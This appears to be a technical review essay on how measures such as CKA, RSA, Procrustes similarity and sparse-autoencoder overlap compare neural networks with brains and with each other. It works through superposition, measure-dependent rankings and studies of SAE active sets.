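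*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that linear predictivity is asymmetric. Units with no counterpart in the brain don't lower a network's score, because their weights can be zero. Suppose a layer contains an exact copy of the recorded activity plus an equal number of unrelated units, and all the units are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The layer's linear predictivity is perfect, but with many images its CKA is only $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$.

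A team at York University led by Kohitij Kar reversed the prediction, using neurons to predict the networks' units, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (InternetUA, 2026). The team used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, and 300 stylised ones. The networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units much worse. Neurons in different brains did not show this asymmetry, so the small number of neurons that an experiment can record is a less likely explanation for it.

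The score also depends on how much neural data is used to fit the mapping. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Schrimpf, 2026) compared over 600 models on eight brain data sets. More pretraining improved the scores only up to a point, and the largest gains came from using more neural data in the fit. Networks' scores are therefore not comparable across studies that used different amounts of neural data.

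### Rankings that change with the measure

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* collects at least three different answers to whether better networks are more brain-like. Scores on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that combines many comparisons, rose with accuracy on a standard image-classification test and then levelled off. One study using RSA found that neither scale nor architecture significantly improved the match to people's judgments of similarity, and another found that more complex models matched human brain activity less well. These studies also differed in their models and data, so the choice of measure may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

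In *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure* (2024), Soni, Srivastava and colleagues found that different measures rank models inconsistently. Wu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the choice of measure can lead to qualitatively different conclusions about which systems are alike. A July 2026 revision softens the title slightly, replacing "profoundly impacted by" with "depend strongly on", but makes the same claim.

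The rankings are fragile partly because the differences between models can be small, so a slight change in the scores is enough to reorder them. *Only Brains Align with Brains* used a standard procedure to compare a wide range of vision models with brain scans of people watching videos, and the models appeared equivalent.

*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024) found that the way a benchmark combines its scores can also affect the conclusions. Brain-Score takes a plain average over its parts. If models' scores for predicting neurons all lie between 0.45 and 0.50, while their scores for predicting behaviour range from 0.2 to 0.7, the averaged ranking mostly reflects behaviour. That ranking can differ from one based on neural scores, because the paper reports that neural and behavioural scores correlate weakly across models, and sometimes negatively.

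In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) applied several similarity measures to the same models and data. The data were recordings from two frontal areas of monkeys' brains, made while the animals attended to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. The models were recurrent networks (networks whose activity feeds back into itself over time) trained on tasks, with three architectures and three types of unit. CKA, Procrustes similarity and linear regression disagreed on which networks were closest to the recordings. They also disagreed on whether most of the networks matched the recordings well, judged against two baselines made by modifying the recordings and comparing them with the originals.

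Evidence from outside the measures does not yet favour one measure for every purpose. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), which shares several authors with the study by Soni and colleagues, compared 19 vision models and found that CKA and Procrustes distance tracked differences in behaviour better than linear predictivity did. This supports using geometry to tell models apart, but the study compared models with each other, and a measure that separates models well need not identify the one closest to a brain. A more direct test is to use a model to control neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (October 2026) described leading models that appeared to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers separated the models by having each one generate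 images meant to set neurons' firing to precise levels, then showing the images to monkeys.

### Optimising data for a high score

Cloos and colleagues also asked what a high similarity score guarantees. They took recordings from five experiments on monkeys and, for each, filled a matrix of the same size with random noise. They then adjusted the matrix's entries step by step until its similarity to the recording was close to 1. As the score rose, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the variable that mattered in the experiment, such as reach direction or object category, from the synthetic data.

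A score counted as good once the classifier had gone 90% of the way from guessing to its accuracy on the real recording. For one of the frontal recordings, the score needed to reach this point ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. The required score also varied between recordings under the same measure. A Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for that recording, but the other frontal recording required more than 0.8. So there is no general threshold above which a model counts as brain-like.

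For the second frontal recording, the synthetic data scored close to 1 on CKA and on ordinary regression without held-out data, but the classifier could tell whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion much less accurately from them than from the real data. Regression with a penalty and held-out data could also give high scores to synthetic data that lacked much of this information. Some synthetic data sets instead made the variable easier to decode than the recording did. Cloos and colleagues suspected that the optimisation had removed noise, but removing the weakest components from the recording did not reproduce the effect.

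The high scores arise because optimisation captures the strongest directions first. Suppose half of a recording's variance lies along one direction and the other half is spread evenly over 50 more, with 1% each. A synthetic data set that copies only the first direction gets these scores:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+50\times0.01^2}}\approx0.99,\qquad R^2=0.5.$$

The Procrustes score that Cloos and colleagues use, an angle rescaled from 0 to 1, is also 0.5. If the variable the animal needs lies in one of the 50 missing directions, a classifier can do no better than chance, even though the CKA score is nearly perfect. Regression is less misleading here, but its score would still be 0.95 for a data set that lacked only the five directions the task depends on.

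On one recording, Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse. *Contravariance Theory* gives a guarantee in the opposite direction, from high CKA to high Procrustes similarity. Cloos and colleagues' example shows that this guarantee must be weak when much of the variance is spread thinly over many directions.

### Similar geometry from different stimulus properties

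Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that a network can also match the brain while responding to different properties of the stimuli. If those properties vary together in the chosen stimuli, the distances between stimuli can be nearly the same in both systems.

Their first experiment is a simulation with two systems whose workings are known. The stimuli are birds, bicycles, dogs and aeroplanes, each a point $x$ in a space of two features. The inner products between the two systems' representations of a pair of stimuli are

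$$\kappa_1(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad \kappa_2(x,x')=\frac{\langle x,x'\rangle}{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}.$$

The first system depends on the distance between two stimuli, and the second depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. Dujmović and colleagues found that the systems' geometries correlated strongly for birds and bicycles, which they call the mimic effect. When they used dogs and aeroplanes instead, with the two systems unchanged, the correlation was low. They call this dependence on the stimuli the modulation effect.

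A simpler set of stimuli gives exact values for both effects. If every stimulus lies at the same distance $r$ from the origin, then $\|x-x'\|^2=2r^2(1-\kappa_2)$, and so

$$\kappa_1=e^{-r^2(1-\kappa_2)/\sigma^2}.$$

This always rises with $\kappa_2$, so the pairs of stimuli have the same order in both systems and RSA with Spearman correlation is exactly 1. Suppose instead that the stimuli lie along two directions 10 degrees apart, with one at distance 1 and another at distance 10 in each direction. In the second system, stimuli in the same direction are identical. In the first, stimuli in the same direction are 9 apart, while the two near stimuli are 0.17 apart and the two far ones 1.74. RSA between the systems is then exactly 0.

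Dujmović and colleagues later found both effects with real recordings from monkeys and humans. They also argue that such coincidences are likely in the data sets researchers usually use, because the categories in those sets are hierarchical. In a set with many animals and many vehicles, for example, many properties separate the two groups, and any of them can produce the same broad geometry. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later paper on the same argument, suggests that this may explain why networks with high RSA scores still fail to reproduce the results of most vision experiments in psychology.

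Many RSA users can fairly reply that they claim only a similar geometry, and Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that careful authors limit their claims this way. But similar geometry alone does not support the inference to shared mechanisms, which is why the rankings mattered. Switching to CKA would not solve this problem, because CKA compares the same inner products. Statistical corrections for a confound help only if the researcher knows what the confound is. A better test uses stimuli chosen so that the competing explanations predict different geometries.

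### Similar decoding with different encoding

Two networks can also have the same geometry even if their individual units respond to inputs differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* distinguishes two ways to read a matrix of activations. Comparing its rows shows how the whole population separates the inputs, which determines what a later stage can decode. Comparing its columns shows how individual units encode the inputs, for example whether each neuron responds to one kind of input or to a mixture. RSA and CKA use only the rows, so they can miss a rotation that turns specialised units into mixed ones without changing any distance between inputs.

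To test this, the study trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. Half were ordinary networks, and the other half had an extra training goal that pushed their hidden units to specialise in single digits. Both kinds classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. The scores below compare each kind with the ordinary networks, averaged over 20 seeds, except for the last row.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised units |
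|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes, share of variance explained | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The drop in the fourth row is large partly because that row measures what the extra training goal was meant to change. The last row is independent evidence that the networks differ in a way that affects behaviour, although the gap is small and the networks are far simpler than those used as models of the brain.

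Recordings from mice gave a similar result. In the retina and the visual cortex, a random 5% of the neurons was enough to bring RSA and CKA with the whole population close to their maximum. A network could therefore match a brain area on these measures while resembling only a small part of it. The study limits the measures to claims about how well a population can be read out, but does not reject them. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, sets the same limit for comparisons between language models and the brain, arguing that a match can constrain hypotheses about the mechanism but does not identify it.

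### A cortical map that held under RSA and CKA

Some conclusions about brains and models do not depend on whether researchers use RSA or CKA. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) used brain scans of eight people who had viewed thousands of photographs of natural scenes. They divided the cortex into 180 parcels per hemisphere. With RSA, they compared each parcel across people and with every layer of 37 vision and language models. The language models received captions instead of the photographs.

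A study found two routes leading out of the early visual cortex. One runs along the underside of the brain and represents the layout of a scene, and the other runs along the side and represents people and animals. Vision models matched both routes, while language models matched mainly the second.

Replacing RSA with CKA did not change the main result, and the parcels' scores under the two measures correlated at 0.91. However, it did change which parcels looked best aligned. The broad map is therefore well supported, but a claim that a particular region is the most model-like would depend on the measure.

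The agreement between RSA and CKA is limited evidence, because The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* points out that the two become equivalent once RSA includes the right centering. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* found that uncorrected CKA has a high chance level on brain scans, which have many voxels and few images. The CKA scores therefore need a bias correction or calibration by shuffling.

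The choice of photographs affected the two routes more than the change of measure did. In the original data, 65% of the images showed people or animals, and removing them sharply reduced the match between people's brains in the side region. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla repeated the analysis on two other data sets. Both routes reappeared, less distinctly, in scans of four people viewing complex scenes. In scans of three people viewing single objects with little background, the side route did not emerge as a separate system. The participants' tasks and the quality of the scans also differed, so the images may not fully explain these results. However, work on speech models has found a similar dependence on the choice of inputs.

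## Networks that share features but score as different

The digit-recognition networks had nearly the same geometry even though their units encoded the digits differently. Conversely, two networks can represent exactly the same features and still get low RSA and CKA scores. One cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2026) states that there is ample evidence for superposition in neural networks. If this is right, a similarity score depends both on which features the two networks have and on how they encode them.

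### Three features in two units

A layer can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction rather than its own unit. When there are more directions than units, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another. The directions can still be nearly perpendicular, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) uses such directions, chosen at random, to prove a bound on how many features fit.

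A small example shows how this affects similarity scores. Suppose three features $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are never negative, occur rarely and independently, and have equal variance. Two networks encode them in two units each:

$$X=[\,z_1,\;z_2-z_3\,],\qquad Y=[\,z_3,\;z_1-z_2\,].$$

When only one feature is active, the activations of either network show which one it is. In $X$, activity in the first unit means $z_1$ is active, a positive value in the second unit means $z_2$ is, and a negative value in the second unit means $z_3$ is. Yet the linear CKA between the networks is $3/5=0.6$. Mean CCA is also below 1, at 0.75, because no invertible linear map turns $X$ into $Y$.

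If $z_2$ and $z_3$ are active together at the same strength, they cancel in $X$, and the network loses both. Whether the features can be recovered therefore depends on how sparse they are. According to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a random encoding almost certainly allows exact recovery if at most $k$ of $f$ features are active at once and the number of units exceeds a constant times $k\ln(f/k)$. For 1,000 features with 8 active at a time, $k\ln(f/k)$ is about 39.

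### What RSA and CKA measure under superposition

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) worked out what the standard measures compute in this situation. Let $Z$ be a matrix with one row per input and one column for each of the $f$ features. The two networks' representations are $X=ZA$ and $Y=ZB$, where each row of $A$ or $B$ is the direction the network gives to one feature. Assume there are many inputs and the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one.

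1. The table of inner products among inputs is $XX^\top=Z\,G_A\,Z^\top$, where $G_A=AA^\top$. This is the Gram matrix of the encoding, and its entries are the inner products between feature directions.
2. The numerator of CKA multiplies the two networks' tables entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives $\operatorname{tr}(Z\,G_A\,Z^\top Z\,G_B\,Z^\top)$.
3. With many inputs, $Z^\top Z$ is close to $n$ times the identity matrix, so the numerator is about $n^2\operatorname{tr}(G_AG_B)$. The same step simplifies the denominator, and the factors of $n^2$ cancel:

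$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)\approx\frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_AG_B)}{\|G_A\|_F\,\|G_B\|_F}.$$

The feature values drop out, leaving the cosine between the two Gram matrices, which is high if both networks place the same features in similar directions. RSA has the same limit if its table holds inner products and the comparison uses Pearson correlation. Liu and colleagues expect Spearman correlation to behave similarly.

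### A score of 0.09 for identical features

Suppose each network has $p$ units and the two networks' directions are independent, with every entry of $A$ and $B$ drawn from a standard normal distribution.

1. The numerator equals $\|A^\top B\|_F^2$. This matrix has $p^2$ entries, each a sum of $f$ products of unrelated numbers, so each has an expected square of $f$. The total is $p^2f$.
2. In the denominator, $\|G_A\|_F^2$ equals $\|A^\top A\|_F^2$. The $p$ diagonal entries are sums of $f$ squares and have an expected square of $f^2+2f$. The other $p(p-1)$ entries have an expected square of $f$. The total is $pf(p+f+1)$, and it is the same for $B$.
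3. Dividing gives

$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{p+f+1}.$$

With 1,000 features in 100 units, the score is $100/1101\approx0.09$, even though the two networks have the same features. Other linear measures are about as low, with linear regression from one network to the other explaining about $p/f=10\%$ of the variance and a mean squared canonical correlation of about 0.10.

A score of 0.09 is above chance if the number of inputs is unlimited, because networks with no features in common would then score 0. But with only 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations of this width would also score about 0.09.

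Liu and colleagues checked the formulas by simulating networks with 1,000 features and 16,384 inputs, using 200 random pairs of encodings for each setting. The simulated scores closely matched the predictions and kept rising with width even after there were enough units to recover every feature. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a network has lost information.

### When fewer shared features give a higher score

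Superposition can also reverse a ranking. If two networks have $f$ features each but share only a fraction $u$ of them, only the shared features contribute to the numerator, and the expected score becomes $u\,p/(p+f+1)$. For 1,000 features per network, this gives:

| Features in common | CKA with 100 units each | CKA with 500 units each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
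| 30% | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Two 500-unit networks that share 30% of their features score slightly higher than two 100-unit networks that share all of them. Among pairs of the same size, those that share more features score higher, so the ranking is wrong only when the pairs differ in how strongly they compress their features.

Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where only one network's width varied. Each network had 1,000 features, with 5 to 20% of them active on an input. In the sparsest setting, the wider network had about 450 units. By the same calculation, its CKA is 0.20 with a 150-unit network that shares all its features and 0.22 with a 450-unit network that shares only 70%. We know that CKA ranks these pairs in the wrong order by shared features, because the simulation fixes which features the networks share.

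### How far the result applies

The 0.09 figure is close to a worst case because it applies when all features have equal variance and are uncorrelated, which is unlikely for features such as "dog" and "outdoors". If the features are correlated or a few have most of the variance, an effective number of features replaces $f$ in the formula. With 50 effective features, the same 100-unit networks would score $100/151\approx0.66$.

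The figure also assumes that the encodings are independent. Features may have similar directions in networks with similar architectures and training data, and Liu and colleagues say their calculation does not cover such networks. The Gram-matrix formula still holds for them, but it requires each layer to be a linear function of its features and does not cover CKA with other kernels or nearest-neighbour overlap.

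Liu and colleagues don't regard the measures as flawed, because the networks in the example do have different geometries and a study of geometry should report this. But it is a mistake to read a low score as evidence that the networks have different features.

### Comparing sparse codes instead

If superposition hides shared features, recovering the features before comparing the networks should raise the score. Liu and colleagues first tested this on small models that learned to compress 1,024 known features into fewer units and then reconstruct them. Models trained from different seeds learned different encodings, and linear regression between their raw activations explained less of the variance as the compression increased. But features recovered from one model predicted the other's activations with an $R^2$ near 1.0 until there were too few units to recover the features.

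These models could learn from the true features, which an SAE trained on a real network does not have. SAEs trained only on the small models' activations closed part of the gap.

Liu and colleagues tested real networks by comparing 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of image models, on 50,000 photographs. Each SAE had twice as many latents as its layer had units, with 64 active at a time. SAE codes from one network predicted the other network's activations better than raw activations did. However, the two SAEs in each pair were trained together so that the code from either network had to reconstruct the activations of both, which favours the codes in this comparison. The abstract also mentions language models, but the paper describes experiments only on image encoders.

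*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) trained each SAE separately, which is a fairer test. It also used a stricter measure, soft matching, which pairs individual units and averages their correlations. Superposition lowers this score directly, because a unit that responds to one feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others.

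The comparisons covered toy models that packed 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units, as well as pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision Transformers (ViTs). Within each pair, the two image networks differed only in random seed, and they were compared at a middle and a deep layer. The table shows how the scores changed when sparse autoencoder (SAE) codes replaced raw activations.

| Comparison | Toy models | Image networks |
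|---|---|---|
| Soft matching, codes from both networks | higher with 16 and 32 units, lower with 8 | higher, except in ResNet50's middle layer |
| Regression from one network's codes to the other's units | generally higher | generally higher |
| Regression from codes to codes | lower, except with 32 units | lower |

The same codes therefore make two networks look more alike under soft matching but less alike under regression from codes to codes. Longon and colleagues suggest that the errors of two imperfect SAEs add up. Soft-matching scores may still rise because superposition lowers the raw scores so much, whereas regression can already undo some of the mixing. The drop in the 8-unit models may have occurred simply because those two models shared few features.

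Replacing a network's activations with its SAE codes also improved predictions of human brain scans. In one participant, the improvement was 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the ViT, and the other three participants showed similar patterns. But nobody knows the true features of these networks, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs may have built new representations instead of undoing superposition.

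### Ten neighbours or a hundred

Bangachev and colleagues ran a broader comparison, training an SAE with 16,384 latents on each of 30 representations from language models, text-embedding models, image models and models trained on both images and text. The codes had 32 active latents for text models, 64 for models trained on both and 128 for image models. They removed latents that fired on more than 10% of the inputs, because these were unlikely to represent a single feature, and those that fired on fewer than 0.001%, because these were probably noise.

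They measured nearest-neighbour overlap on captioned photographs, averaging over ten random samples of 1,000. With $k=10$, most pairs of models overlapped more when compared using sparse codes than when compared using the original activations. The gains were largest between models of different modalities and small between language models and between text embeddings, which already had very high overlap. The image model ViT-MAE matched other models unusually poorly on the original activations, and sparse codes removed most of this gap.

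With $k=100$, the overlap consistently fell. The models, inputs and codes were the same, so whether sparse codes appeared to make models more alike depended only on the number of neighbours. Halving the number of latents made no qualitative difference.

Bangachev and colleagues attribute the fall to scale. A hundred neighbours are a tenth of the sample, so at $k=100$ the measure reflects broad geometry, which they do not expect models to share. The fall fits this explanation, but removing latents that fire on more than 10% of the inputs may also contribute to it. These latents may mark broad categories, such as photographs with people in them, so removing them would discard information about large groups.

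Sparse codes can also overlap too little to rank neighbours reliably. If all 16,384 latents fired equally often, two unrelated captions with 32 active latents each would share $32^2/16384\approx0.06$ of a latent on average. Most pairs would have a similarity of exactly 0, and the order among them would be arbitrary. Real firing rates are uneven, so ties are less common, but the ranking of distant neighbours may still depend on a few shared latents. Counting ties and comparing codes with and without the common latents would help separate these explanations.

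A different test suggests that the codes have something in common. Bangachev and colleagues found the one-to-one pairing of latents that maximized the correlation between two models' codes, then repeated the search with the inputs shuffled. The real correlation exceeded the average shuffled one by thousands of standard deviations. This rules out chance but doesn't show how many features the models share, because a large data set makes the standard deviation very small. It also doesn't show whether the SAEs would find the same latents if trained from another seed.

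### Why CKA is hard to read on sparse codes

Bangachev and colleagues also computed CKA, bias-corrected CKA and SVCCA on the sparse codes but chose not to interpret the results, because SAE training forces every code to be sparse and non-negative, which imposes a common geometry whatever the codes represent. For example, non-negative codes all lie in the same corner of the space, so no two can have a negative inner product.

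Centering removes the average code, but sparsity still distorts linear CKA. Two different inputs share few active latents, so the table of inner products has large entries on its diagonal and values near zero almost everywhere else. Any two such tables look alike. If all 16,384 latents had equal variance, two unrelated sets of codes for 1,000 inputs would have a CKA of 0.94, according to the chance-level formula $d/(d+n-1)$. Uneven firing rates lower this figure by an amount that varies between SAEs.

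Bias correction or calibration by shuffling can help show whether two sets of codes are related. A CKA score on sparse codes is still not directly comparable with one on the original activations, because the SAE also changes how much variance each feature contributes.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used measures such as SVCCA to compare the feature spaces of SAEs from different language models, and reported that the spaces were similar. The objection about non-negative codes applies only if the comparison uses latent activations, since decoder vectors can have negative entries.

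## Cosine similarity and set overlap between the sparse codes of two inputs

Comparing the sparse codes of two inputs to the same SAE does not require matching latents. The analyst only has to choose between a measure that uses the sizes of the activations, such as cosine similarity, and one that uses only which latents exceed the activation threshold, such as Jaccard similarity.

### Two worked examples

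The table compares two pairs of codes. The last column counts a latent as active only if its activation exceeds 2.

| Codes | Cosine | Jaccard, threshold 0 | Jaccard, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10,1,1,1,0,0,0)$ and $(10,0,0,0,1,1,1)$ | 0.97 | 0.14 | 1 |
| $(10,1,1)$ and $(1,10,1)$ | 0.21 | 1 | 0 |

In the first pair, the inner product is 100 and each code has squared length 103, so the cosine is $100/103\approx0.97$. The codes share one of the seven latents active in either code, so the Jaccard similarity is $1/7\approx0.14$. In the second pair, the cosine is $21/102\approx0.21$.

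Raising the threshold from 0 to 2 removes all the weak latents and reverses Jaccard's ranking of the two pairs. The higher threshold is better if activations of 1 are noise, but if those activations represent real, faint properties of the input, it discards most of what the codes contain.

Most of the gap between cosine and Jaccard comes from ignoring magnitudes, not from the formula for overlap. If we replace every positive activation with 1, the cosine between two codes with active sets $A$ and $B$ becomes

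$$c=\frac{|A\cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}.$$

Binarizing the codes lowers the first pair's cosine similarity from 0.97 to 0.25, and switching to Jaccard similarity then lowers the score only to 0.14. When all active sets have the same size, Jaccard similarity equals $c/(2-c)$, where $c$ is the binary cosine, so the two measures rank pairs identically.

Some experimental evidence suggests that this loss matters. In *Binary Sparse Codes*, Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) compared several ways of encoding 1,000 images of handwritten digits with 16 active units out of 1,024. Of the trained methods, dictionary learning, a relative of SAEs that produces continuous codes, was the worst at preserving the similarities among images. They attribute this to the final step, which kept the 16 largest activations and made the codes binary. But the methods also differed in other ways, so the binary step may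 not be the only cause.

### How the activation rule affects overlap

How an SAE sets latents to zero also affects the active set. With a plain ReLU, any latent with a positive activation is active, so an analyst's threshold slightly above zero can remove many latents. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and outputs zero below it, so the analyst's threshold has no effect until it reaches the lowest learned threshold.

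A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores on each input. If all $k$ scores are positive, a new latent can become active only if another becomes inactive. Suppose 64 latents are active and a change to the input activates 16 new ones. An SAE with learned thresholds can keep all 64 active, in which case the Jaccard similarity between the old and new sets is $64/80=0.8$. A TopK SAE has to drop 16 of them, which lowers the similarity to $48/80=0.6$. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs during training and later uses an estimated threshold, so the number of active latents can vary between inputs.

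Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often active latents in TopK SAEs drop out when someone paraphrases a text. In a layer of GPT-2, the active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest above it 0.6%. One latent fell from 128th, the last rank selected, to 155th. Latents with firing rates between 0.5% and 5% stayed active in 64.5% of cases with $k=32$ but only 49.7% with $k=128$, even though the larger $k$ gave better reconstructions. Huang and colleagues explain that scores near the cutoff are closer together when $k$ is large, so a small change can reorder them. They also note that with a large $k$ the lowest selected score is often negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so a new latent doesn't always displace an active one.

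### Human categories under cosine and Jaccard

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used cosine similarity and clustering to test whether language models organise concepts as people do. Their data, from three psychology studies of the 1970s, covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For each of more than 40 models, they sorted the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if two groupings agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. The best layer of each model scored about 0.55 on average. To test typicality, they computed the cosine between each item and the name of its category, then correlated these cosines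 with the human ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. They concluded that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure.

Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the study with Jaccard similarity between active sets. Researchers can often describe what a single latent responds to, so overlap between active sets might match human concepts better than cosine between the original activations. They tested eight models and 35 SAEs as follows:

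1. Insert each word into the sentence "This is a {word}." and record the activations at the word's own tokens in every layer.
2. For the cosine, average the activation vectors over the word's tokens.
3. For Jaccard, pass each token through the SAE and collect every latent that is above zero on at least one of them.
4. Turn each similarity $s$ into a distance $1-s$ and cluster the items with k-medoids, a method that needs only pairwise distances. Compare the clusters with the human categories.

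Google's Gemma 3 models have SAEs at several levels of sparsity. The table gives the AMI at the best layer for the sparsest (L0 of about 10 to 20) and least sparse SAEs (60 to 150). Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and the second is for one with about 262,000.

| Model | Cosine, original activations | Jaccard, sparsest SAEs | Jaccard, least sparse SAEs |
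|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.398, 0.419 | 0.421, 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.415, 0.391 | 0.456, 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367, 0.378 | 0.466, 0.432 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.376, 0.357 | 0.461, 0.409 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.385, 0.359 | 0.439, 0.444 |

Jaccard similarity recovered the categories far better than chance, but usually less well than cosine. It did better than cosine on only four of the 35 SAEs, all from the least sparse group. The gap was larger for Llama 3.1 8B (0.43 for cosine, 0.30 for Jaccard) and GPT-2 Small (0.30 and 0.22) than for Mistral 7B (0.31 and 0.29).

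For the Gemma models, the weakening depends on the sparsity level. The least sparse SAEs average 0.446, almost equal to cosine's 0.447, while the sparsest average 0.385. One possible reason is that small sets give coarse scores. If two words have 15 active latents each, their Jaccard similarity can take only 16 values, so the clustering method has to resolve many ties.

With Jaccard, as with cosine, the correlation with human typicality ratings fluctuated around zero in most categories. Jaccard's rankings of the items agreed much better with cosine's rankings at the same layer than with the human rankings, so active sets reflect similarity within the model more than similarity as people judge it.

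Bolik and colleagues reported no cosine similarity between the SAE codes, so we can't tell whether the scores fell because of the SAE or because the comparison ignored magnitudes. Collecting latents over several tokens also gives longer words larger sets, whereas averaging keeps every word's vector comparable. A one-token word with 100 active latents and a three-token word with 250 cannot have a Jaccard similarity above 0.4, even if they mean the same thing. Some of the clusters may therefore reflect how the model splits words into tokens.

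### Adding an adjective to a noun

Bolik and colleagues then tested how active sets change when an input's meaning changes slightly. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if each latent stood for one property, adding "yellow" should add latents without removing any. They first checked that SAEs can behave this way by using artificial activations built as sums of known features. When two features were present together, the active set was close to the union of the sets for each feature alone, provided the SAE was wide enough.

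For the real test they built 200 sequences, each starting with a noun and adding up to five adjectives in front of it. They always compared the active sets at the noun's own tokens. If $A_0$ is the active set for the bare noun and $A_k$ the set with $k$ adjectives, the rate of lost latents is

$$R_k=\frac{|A_0\setminus A_k|}{|A_0|}.$$

Adding adjectives typically removed between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. This share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth, and in deep layers a single adjective removed about half of the noun's latents. Later adjectives usually removed fewer latents than the first. If the set of active latents stays the same size, losing a share $R$ gives a Jaccard similarity of $(1-R)/(1+R)$, so these losses correspond to scores between 0.67 and 0.25. Latents that are active on nearly every input are rarely lost, so the share lost among more specific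 latents is probably higher.

Bolik and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between human judgments of conceptual change and changes in the active set. However, they assumed the human judgments and did not ask people how much an adjective changes a concept.

The loss may also have little to do with adjectives. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed 1,000 prompts in several ways and compared the active sets at the end of a phrase that stayed in place. These are averages over 27 SAEs:

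| Change to the prompt | Jaccard | Latents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added | 0.38 | 47% |
| Punctuation added | 0.69 | 19% |
| A word replaced by one of the same type | 0.78 | 13% |

In many layers, adding an irrelevant sentence (such as one about an office window before a request about concert tickets) removed about as many latents as adding an adjective did. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different SAEs, so the figures are only a rough baseline. Still, they suggest that much of the loss comes from a general sensitivity to context rather than a failure to combine "yellow" with "shovel". Adding irrelevant text before the same nouns would test this directly.

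### The model, the SAE or the threshold

The noun's latents could be lost because the model represents the noun differently after an adjective, because the SAE encodes a similar representation differently, or because a small change pushes latents below the threshold.

Mei and Ma have evidence that adding an irrelevant sentence to the input of Pythia-70M, a small language model, changed the latents mainly because the model mixed information from that sentence into later tokens. When they blocked this mixing, the average change in the most consistently affected latents fell to 5.5% of its former size. An adjective directly before a noun could plausibly change latents in the same way.

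Bolik and colleagues also found signs of such a change in the model. They applied each layer's SAE to the activations of earlier layers and found that, in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the same phrase. The model may have used the properties these latents represent and then stopped representing them. But an SAE trained on one layer may not work correctly on another layer's activations.

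To study the threshold, they looked at each lost latent's pre-activation, which is its value before the activation rule sets anything to zero. They called it near zero if it lay between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, and negative if below $-\theta$. For JumpReLU SAEs, $\theta$ was the latent's learned threshold, and for other SAEs 0.1. Among lost latents that had been active in an earlier layer of Gemma 3 270M, about 80% were near zero at the noun and few were negative. In Mistral 7B, almost all such latents were negative.

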